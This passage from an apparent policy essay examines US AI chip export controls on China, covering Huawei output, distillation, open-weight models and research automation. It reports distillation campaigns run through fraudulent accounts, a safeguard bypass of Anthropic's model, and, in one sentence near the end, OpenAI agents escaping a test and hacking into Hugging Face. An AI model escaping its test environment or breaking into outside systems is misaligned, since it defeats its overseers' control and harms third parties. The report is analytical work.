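Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its new SuperPoD connects 8,192 Ascend chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. But the links between distant chips in a SuperPoD are slower and can become congested. Building larger systems also doesn't relieve a shortage of chips. All the Ascend 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

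### How much Huawei produces

American officials and commentators often say that Huawei makes 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing power as American companies do. The figure comes from IFP, which compared Chinese output in 2026 with all American production, not just Nvidia's. According to Feith, the underlying numbers are the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. Other estimates are higher.

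| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 300,000 chips, with no new foreign memory | Not given |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million chips, or 2 million on high assumptions | Under 3 per cent of Nvidia's, or 4 per cent |
| IFP, December 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1 to 2 per cent of US production |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Under 4 per cent of Nvidia's |

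Epoch AI's count of 1.5 million chips is five times that of Patel and colleagues, mainly because it includes more sources of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would have to rely on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for only 240,000 chips, slightly fewer than Patel and colleagues expected. It also counts 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 made from the old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei found a use for it in the 950PR.

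Measured by eight-bit speed, IFP's range equals about 140,000 to 360,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's 880,000. The 1 to 2 per cent figure is therefore probably too low for everything Huawei will make in 2026. It is probably too high for what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, which is closer to half of one per cent of Nvidia's output. Even half of one per cent may be too high if Downing is right that no Chinese maker has HBM in volume.

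These estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from other analysts, and its forecast of Chinese memory production uses SemiAnalysis's figures. Outside estimates differed widely even for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, while SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 from Huawei. American Affairs notes that China's commerce ministry has since blacklisted TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, which will make the estimates harder to check. Still, a twofold error would not change the conclusion, because the gap with Nvidia is about 25-fold.

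Epoch AI also projects how the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei will change if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, CXMT's expansion cuts Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times, so the total gap is still about a hundredfold. After that, faster chips would help Huawei more than additional memory, but it needs better lithography or successful stacking to make them.

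A very optimistic forecast has Huawei making the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would considerably reduce the American advantage in new computing power. As far as Chinese chips are concerned, the third premise should therefore hold until about the end of the decade, which is long enough for a government that wants to delay China by a few years but not for one that wants to shut it out for good.

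China's chipmaking could progress faster than expected. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei has brought the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But an earlier launch only helps if there is memory to put in the chip. Even in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to stress progress, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

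### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Chinese suppliers are gaining share in their home market. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that domestic firms will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites projections from the brokerage Bernstein that put Huawei alone at about 50 per cent and Nvidia at 8 per cent, down from 39 per cent in 2024. Market share does not measure how much computing power Chinese buyers get. If Washington bars Nvidia from the market, or Beijing discourages purchases from it, the domestic share rises even if Chinese factories make no more chips.

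CSIS's analysts argue that the controls created willing customers for Chinese chipmaking tools, which decades of subsidies had failed to do. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014 and aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own needs by 2025, but it reached only about 30 per cent. Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines because they were better, but domestic ones looked safer once foreign supplies became uncertain. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, concludes that Washington should lift its controls on memory and restrict only the most advanced technology.

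The unsigned Asia Society essay, which calls American policy a "technology siege", rejects Triolo's view. Like Feith, it points out that China's drive to make its own chips began in 2014, before the controls, and it argues that the controls forced Chinese firms to use worse equipment at a critical time. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, supports that timeline with passages from Chinese plans from 2015 onwards. It adds that because their chips are weaker, Chinese firms need more of them, more electricity and larger data centres to get the same result.

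CSIS agrees that China's drive to make its own chips began in 2014, so the dispute is about whether it would have gone as fast without the controls. The jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share is good evidence that it would not. However, CSIS itself thinks the gains probably came from machines for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly do not restrict. The gains are therefore better evidence that Chinese buyers are hedging against future bans than that China is replacing the machines it has already lost access to.

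The dispute also conflates two kinds of control that affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on HBM and lithography machines keeps it from making enough chips for them. Demand for Huawei's chips currently exceeds supply. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have built more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. On that estimate, Triolo's proposal to allow memory exports would raise Chinese chip output more than any other single change. The controls have probably sped up China's efforts to become self-reliant while limiting its output of AI chips, and those efforts will matter more as Chinese memory and machines improve.

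### What the studies of Chinese firms found

Economists have tried to measure how export controls changed the behaviour of Chinese firms. Most use difference-in-differences. They measure the change in firms affected by a control, subtract the change in similar unaffected firms over the same years, and attribute the remainder to the control.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, has the cleanest design. It studies a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. Officials initially listed 77 product types but then dropped 18, so firms that imported the dropped products make a natural comparison group. The firms that lost access raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patenting by 41.3 per cent, and had 30.4 per cent more active inventors.

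Most other studies look at firms on the Entity List. They include *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025), and a 2026 study by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* tracks the suppliers of listed firms.

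| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges | Research intensity up 16.58 per cent the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched firms, 2015–2022 | No rise in research spending or intensity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Firms on Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | More patents and research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Firms in the Orbis company database | Lower revenue, employment and assets |
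| *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* | Suppliers of listed firms | Share prices up 3.48 per cent for Chinese suppliers and down 2.93 per cent for American ones, relative to expected returns |

The Entity List results conflict. Work using the international patent database PATSTAT even finds that listed firms produce fewer and less valuable patents afterwards. The results call for caution, partly because Washington lists companies that are already advancing in sensitive fields and might have spent more on research anyway. Beijing may also give them extra subsidies once they are listed. The 2007 study largely avoids the problem of how firms are selected, but its firms lost access to a wide range of industrial goods, many of them much easier to replace than a lithography machine.

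Research intensity can mislead too. It usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls. If a firm's revenue dropped by 14 per cent and its research budget stayed the same, its intensity would rise by about 16.3 per cent, nearly the whole effect that Hu and colleagues found. Albertson and colleagues found that listing reduces revenue, so some of the apparent surge in research may reflect lost revenue.

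The share-price result fits CSIS's argument best because it shows that investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain the business that American suppliers lost. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also found that those Chinese suppliers patented more. State-owned firms led the increase, and they may have been responding to government orders as much as to market demand.

Patents are also limited as evidence. Chinese firms have often filed them to earn subsidies or meet targets, and a patent on a way to stack memory does not show how many stacks come out working. Firms usually keep the know-how that raises a factory's yield secret. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches the wording of 6.7 million Chinese patents to scientific papers from around the world to find where the ideas came from. This is a good measure of dependence on American science, but China's chipmakers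 are short of machines and memory more than ideas. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with others. This may be because less American technology is reaching China, or because American firms see no point in protecting products they can no longer sell there.

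### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in the late 1960s, when Western export controls limited its access to computers. Soviet designers had built good machines, including the fast BESM-6, but their different models could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same software. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, objected to copying the System/360, but the Soviet government decided to do so and shared the work with its Eastern European allies.

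Soviet engineers could copy the parts of IBM's System/360 that consisted of information. IBM's manuals described the instructions that the machine accepted, and its programs came on tapes that anyone could duplicate. The copies, known as the Unified System or Ryad, ran adapted versions of IBM's operating systems and gave Soviet users a library of software that would have taken many years to write. The hardware was much harder to copy because Soviet factories struggled to make reliable integrated circuits and disk drives, which depend on pure materials, precise machines and experience on the factory floor.

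IBM delivered its first System/360s in 1965, and Soviet production of the copies began around 1972. By then IBM was selling the System/370. Ryad machines modelled on the 370 followed in about 1977, again some seven years after the original. Copying tends to preserve a lag because the copier cannot start until the leader's product exists. If a copy takes c years and the leader brings out a new generation every p years, the copier's lag grows from c years when a copy appears to c + p years just before the next one, and it shrinks from one generation to the next only if the copier gets faster.

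Huawei has made one choice like the Soviet one, using some of the Ascend 950's scarce silicon to support CUDA's style of programming so that developers can move software from Nvidia's chips more easily. Otherwise Huawei designs its own processors and does not have to wait for Nvidia's. Its customers also complain and go back to Nvidia when they can, whereas Soviet factories worked to output targets and their customers had to take what the plan assigned them. The seven-year Soviet lag is therefore a poor forecast for China, and the embargo was only one of its causes. But China, like the Soviet Union, has trouble with manufacturing. Its engineers can match a competitor's instructions and circuit designs within a few years, but they still cannot make HBM in volume or print circuits as dense as TSMC's.

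## Whether efficiency, copying and open models make up for fewer chips

China's shortage of AI chips will probably last until about the end of the decade, so the third premise of the argument for denial also depends on whether Chinese laboratories can do without the chips they lack. To some extent they can, because more efficient training, distillation, open-weight releases and the movement of researchers all substitute knowledge for hardware. But American laboratories can use the same efficient methods on far more chips, and a laboratory can copy an advance only after another laboratory has made it.

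### Why knowledge is harder to deny than goods

Training methods spread more easily than smuggled chips, because a method costs almost nothing to copy and any number of people can use it at once, while each additional laboratory needs another shipment of chips. Researchers also publish many methods to get credit from their colleagues.

American limits on encryption ran into this problem in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and longer keys are harder to guess. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the decade American firms could readily export mass-market encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, cracked one in eight days using the idle time of about 120 workstations and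 a few larger computers.

Foreigners could get strong encryption for free. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The export rules exempted printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and rebuilt the program. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, blame academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry for the failure of the controls, which the US government had largely dismantled by 2000.

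AI is only partly like encryption. An encryption program is small, runs on any computer and can stay secure for decades, so a single leak permanently defeated controls on encryption. A frontier model needs a data centre to train and several expensive chips to run, and better models overtake it within a year. The target state therefore keeps needing new leaks, and the denying state can gain by delaying them even if it never prevents one.

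### More efficient training

DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that made do with less computing power. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, but that figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips.

DeepSeek saved computing power in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with eight-bit instead of sixteen-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's speed and halves the data it has to move. The H800's weakness was its slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to sub-networks on at most four servers and scheduled the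 exchanges between chips to happen while the chips were calculating.

DeepSeek's engineering was excellent, but it does not show that a laboratory can do without fast chips. DeepSeek's H800 chips matched the restricted H100 in AI arithmetic, so the company overcame a poorly designed export limit more than a shortage of computing power.

V3 was not far ahead of the general trend in efficiency either. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes

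6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a sixth of the number used for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's number at 2.1 × 10^25, about twice EA Crux Project's round figure. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a sixth is also what a model as good as GPT-4 should by then have needed. V3 was a better model than GPT-4, so it was somewhat ahead of that trend. But the trend itself is uncertain. If the compute needed halves every five months, the fast end of the estimates, an eighteenth would have been enough to match GPT-4.

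Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are an outdated chokepoint because laboratories can now improve their models with better algorithms and designs. It doesn't estimate how many chips these improvements replace. The argument holds for any fixed level of capability. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that matching a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than ten million in 2026, and conclude that any determined state can build models about a year behind the best. A government that tries to keep a particular civilian capability from China permanently will therefore fail.

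Catching up with a moving frontier is much harder. To offset a sevenfold shortage of compute through efficiency alone, Chinese laboratories would need methods seven times as efficient as the American ones. With efficiency doubling every eight months, they would have to be nearly two years ahead in algorithms and keep their methods secret. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a secret doubling of efficiency would shorten the lag by about three months, but only until American laboratories found the same method. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, while the leading American laboratories publish few of theirs, so the open exchange of ideas may help the American laboratories more than the Chinese ones.

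A shortage of chips could still lead Chinese researchers to work harder on efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for topics such as compressing models and saving memory. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese output on these topics rose relative to American output. But they subtracted the number of American papers from the number of Chinese ones without dividing either by the country's total output, and Chinese AI publishing was growing quickly overall. The same method would probably show a rise in any popular topic, so it cannot show that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on.

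### Distillation

A laboratory that distils a stronger model can train its own model on the stronger one's answers, but it can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese laboratories.

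Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This copying produced little text by the standards of AI training. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation therefore cannot replace the main training run, in which a model gains general knowledge of language and the world. It saves work later, when developers turn that raw model into a good programmer or assistant.

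Anthropic claims that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale also requires advanced chips. The claim is right about the model that does the learning, which somebody first has to train, but it is weaker for the copying itself. Training V3 on another 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2 per cent of the compute used in its original run, though practising on tasks that Claude had written or graded would take more. Anthropic has also long supported export controls, so it is not neutral on the question.

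Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much distillation has helped. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public record does not show how central it is to any one laboratory's work. The best figure available is DeepSeek's reported internal estimate, which implies a benefit of three to six months. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic found seem few for such a large effect, but Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own models. In the same month, according to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories, and was disguising its attempts in new ways. Other Chinese laboratories can also learn indirectly from the open-weight models of those that distilled.

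Skills copied by distillation lag behind the original, as the Soviet copies of IBM's computers did. If a laboratory needs three months to collect answers, train on them and test the result, it will stay at least three months behind the leader's public models in any skill it gets only by copying, and further behind the models the leader keeps to itself. It can still overtake the leader in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming, because its model can improve there by trial and error without the leader's answers. Distillation gives the model a good starting point, but the laboratory needs its own chips for that further training.

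American companies have tried to make copying harder. Anthropic trained classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic, tightened checks on the student, research and start-up accounts that copiers often used, and began developing ways to make its answers less useful for training. But each prompt looks ordinary by itself, so companies can detect copying only from the volume and repetition of prompts, and a reseller with thousands of accounts can hide both.

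The government followed in April 2026, when a White House memo promised to share intelligence with the companies and explore penalties, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the entities responsible, and would allow but not require sanctions. Just Security notes that neither step had any consequences for the Chinese laboratories, and that fear of antitrust law still limited what American companies told each other about the attacks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. The companies' safeguards reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, so they have probably had more effect so far than the government's measures.

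### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights makes scarce computing power go further. Once DeepSeek or Moonshot has trained a model, other Chinese companies can adapt it at a small fraction of the cost of training their own. People who download the model also run it on their own chips, which outside China may be Nvidia chips that the developer could not import. The developer then doesn't have to run the model for these users, which is probably the work most limited by the chip shortage.

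A developer that releases a model openly loses revenue, and the largest open models are too big for most users to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. A user needs five of Nvidia's B300 chips just to hold them.

Outside developers also improve open models. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted, using scores from a public leaderboard up to March 2025. The best adapted versions often matched or beat the official ones. Their advantage was smaller for larger models, so outside help seems to add least at the frontier. Some of the advantage may be luck, because the best of 1,792 attempts will usually beat the best of 189 even if both groups are equally good on average.

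In the same study, Jin and colleagues examined whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often programmers "forked", or made their own copies of, projects on the code-sharing website GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China, or one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the series they associate with the United States.

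The study's "China" and "US" labels are based on the time of day a fork was made, not on where the project came from or where the developer lived. Forks made up to and including the hour of 17:00 were assigned to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series covers 18 of the 24 hours, including the European working day and the morning in New York. The study also compares numbers of forks, not percentages, so an equal percentage rise around the world would look larger in the Chinese series. The longer period alone would probably not produce a twelvefold difference, but it makes the size of the difference hard to interpret.

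Other events in the same weeks could also explain part of the rise. The study measures changes from the week before each event, and in October 2022 that week fell in China's National Day holiday, when many developers were off work. Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with unrelated ones, which should remove much of any holiday effect but not the effect of new AI releases.

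The result is therefore consistent with denial encouraging openness, but it is weak evidence of a causal link. Jin and colleagues call it an association, and they note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls. Even a proven causal link would not show that openness makes up for missing chips, because a project can be forked, or copied, without anyone improving it.

### The movement of researchers

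Experienced researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which ideas did not work and how to rescue a failing training run. The United States has limited the sharing of some such expertise in chip-making since October 2022, by requiring Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, but that rule did not extend to AI research.

A recruited researcher brings valuable knowledge, but it soon goes out of date. Suppose that a laboratory's methods are eight months behind and a new recruit brings them up to date. The laboratory's efficiency doubles, which again cuts its lag by about three months. Eight months later, the leader has doubled its efficiency again, and the laboratory needs another recruit or an advance of its own. Hiring researchers also doesn't give the laboratory more chips for testing new ideas.

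Restricting movement can hurt the leader too, because the United States relies on researchers from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. Together, the figures imply that arrivals had already roughly halved by 2024. They do not show how many people went to China instead, or how many left the United States. But a government that turns researchers away to protect its secrets also loses the work they would have done for its laboratories.

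### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, at first seemed to show that China could manage with fewer chips. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost 40 per cent less. scaling01 also rated it equal to Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that gets the most out of a chip, a skill especially useful to a laboratory short of chips.

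The British and American governments' evaluators published a very different result a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

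The evaluators also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to compare capabilities, so the public may not be able to get the same results from those models.

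Distillation may explain the uneven results, as The Decoder suggested after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. Fable 5's filters pass risky security questions to the older Opus 4.8, so anyone copying Fable 5 would learn little about its hacking skills. But Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left little time to train on its answers. If Moonshot copied Anthropic's models, it probably relied mostly on earlier ones. Moonshot may also have cared less about cyber skills, since none of the 35 tests it published with Kimi K3 covers them.

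Kimi K3 is a poor test of whether a laboratory can do without chips, because Moonshot trains its models on chips it rents abroad. The model also did not save much compute. scaling01 thinks it is larger than Opus 4.8 and finds that it needs more computation to reason through a problem than American models do. scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models that July because they were unsure what the government would let them release. If so, part of China's apparent progress that month came from American companies delaying their releases.

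### When the United States controlled the models themselves

The surest way to stop people copying a model is not to sell it. In June 2026, the US government nearly forced Anthropic to do this, though mainly for other reasons. On 9 June, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

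According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was the first in which the department treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one over a network as an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

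The reported trigger was a method Amazon researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Policy Press also cites a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws Fable 5 had found for the researchers. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But if it was right, Washington had repeated its mistake with encryption by withholding an American product while foreigners could get the same capability elsewhere.

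The order took little from China, where Anthropic already refused to sell. At most, it cut off Chinese users who were getting access through resellers, and for less than three weeks. Allies lost services they had been buying lawfully. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset". *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time and saw foreign customers start looking for alternatives to American technology. By 2026, he writes, 46 countries were already putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own.

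Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system, which Europe built, despite its alliance with the United States, partly because Washington could switch off GPS. But they conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models by itself. For most allies, the realistic protection against losing access is therefore an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown, and its shares rose by as much as 48 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026).

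On 26 June the government let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

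Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That is probably true over several years, but a closed model is much easier to withhold for a few months than an encryption program was, because its developer can keep the weights on its own servers and choose its customers. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. A restricted release gives copiers fewer ways to access the model and does less harm than a worldwide shutdown, but while it lasts, most of the leading country's own companies, hospitals and universities cannot use the best model either.

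## Whether a lead of months matters outside the military

The fourth premise of the argument for denial is that a lead of a few months matters in civilian fields. The controls may have lengthened China's lag by only that much. Such a lead matters most in AI research, where it could grow if models begin to build their successors. In most other fields, how quickly firms and public services adopt AI probably matters more than a few months' difference between the best models.

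### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. Under full research automation, also called recursive self-improvement, they would do all of it. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power before full automation arrives, while Jensen Huang and others in the industry treat full automation as one more step in the ordinary development of AI.

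For progress to speed up by itself, each improvement in AI has to help research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this condition with a standard model from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective number of researchers, then

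dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of effective researchers, E, is proportional to the quality of the software, A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above one and slows down if r is below one.

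With average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

A rival that started down the same accelerating path seven months after the leader, with the same resources, would stay seven months behind, but the gap in software quality would grow much larger. If quality doubled steadily every 4.5 months, a seven-month lead would make the leader's software about three times as good as the rival's. On the accelerating path, the leader completes its ninth doubling after about 17 months, when the rival has not quite completed its third. The leader's software is then about 70 times as good as the rival's.

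A shortage of chips would also lengthen the lag, because the rival could run fewer automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. A rival with half as many chips could run half as many researchers. If research output were proportional to their number, the rival would take twice as long to complete the same nine doublings, adding about 17 months to its lag. At today's growth rates, halving a rival's compute adds only three to six months. The strongest civilian reason for denying chips is therefore that the same shortage could delay the rival much longer once AI does the research. The effect would be smaller if millions of automated researchers duplicated one another's work.

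Nobody knows whether r is above one. Chan and colleagues use estimates from three fields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the fields the margin of error extends below one. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks AI can do (capability) from the amount of research it gets out of each chip (efficiency), which the simple model combines. Research has to wait for people if AI cannot do some essential task, and a fixed stock of chips cannot do enough of it if each task needs a great deal of computing power. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, which in the model means that the return on each must exceed one. Tadepalli puts the return at 3.45 for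 capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Progress sustained its own acceleration in 49 per cent of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. His model leaves out the chips that laboratories need for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of those would stop the process.

### How much research AI already does

At the leading laboratories, AI does much of the routine work, but people still do most of the directing. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that AI did none of the work without human involvement. Even if AI did that 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before,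 research and development would go only about 35 per cent faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every human working day. People still chose the priorities, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for running finished models.

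OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and find that AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than tests. He finds that estimates based on METR's tests overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents complete 80 per cent of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's agents and 41 for Google's. If task length doubles every three months, a 33-fold overestimate makes the forecast about 15 months too early. Naam also finds that the discrepancy is growing, which would delay the date further.

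Other bottlenecks could limit the acceleration. Training runs can last three months or more, and some fields lack the data for further progress. Experiments may also have to grow as the largest models do. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not sustain an explosion. The country with more chips would still advance faster in that case, but its lead would not grow explosively. METR (2026) considers several such limits, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

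The leader may also have to slow down for safety. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to fully automate research safely. In the summer of 2026, it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A lead of several months gives the leader time for such pauses, which is one reason some advocates of slowing frontier development also want strict controls on China.

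### Ding's case for adoption

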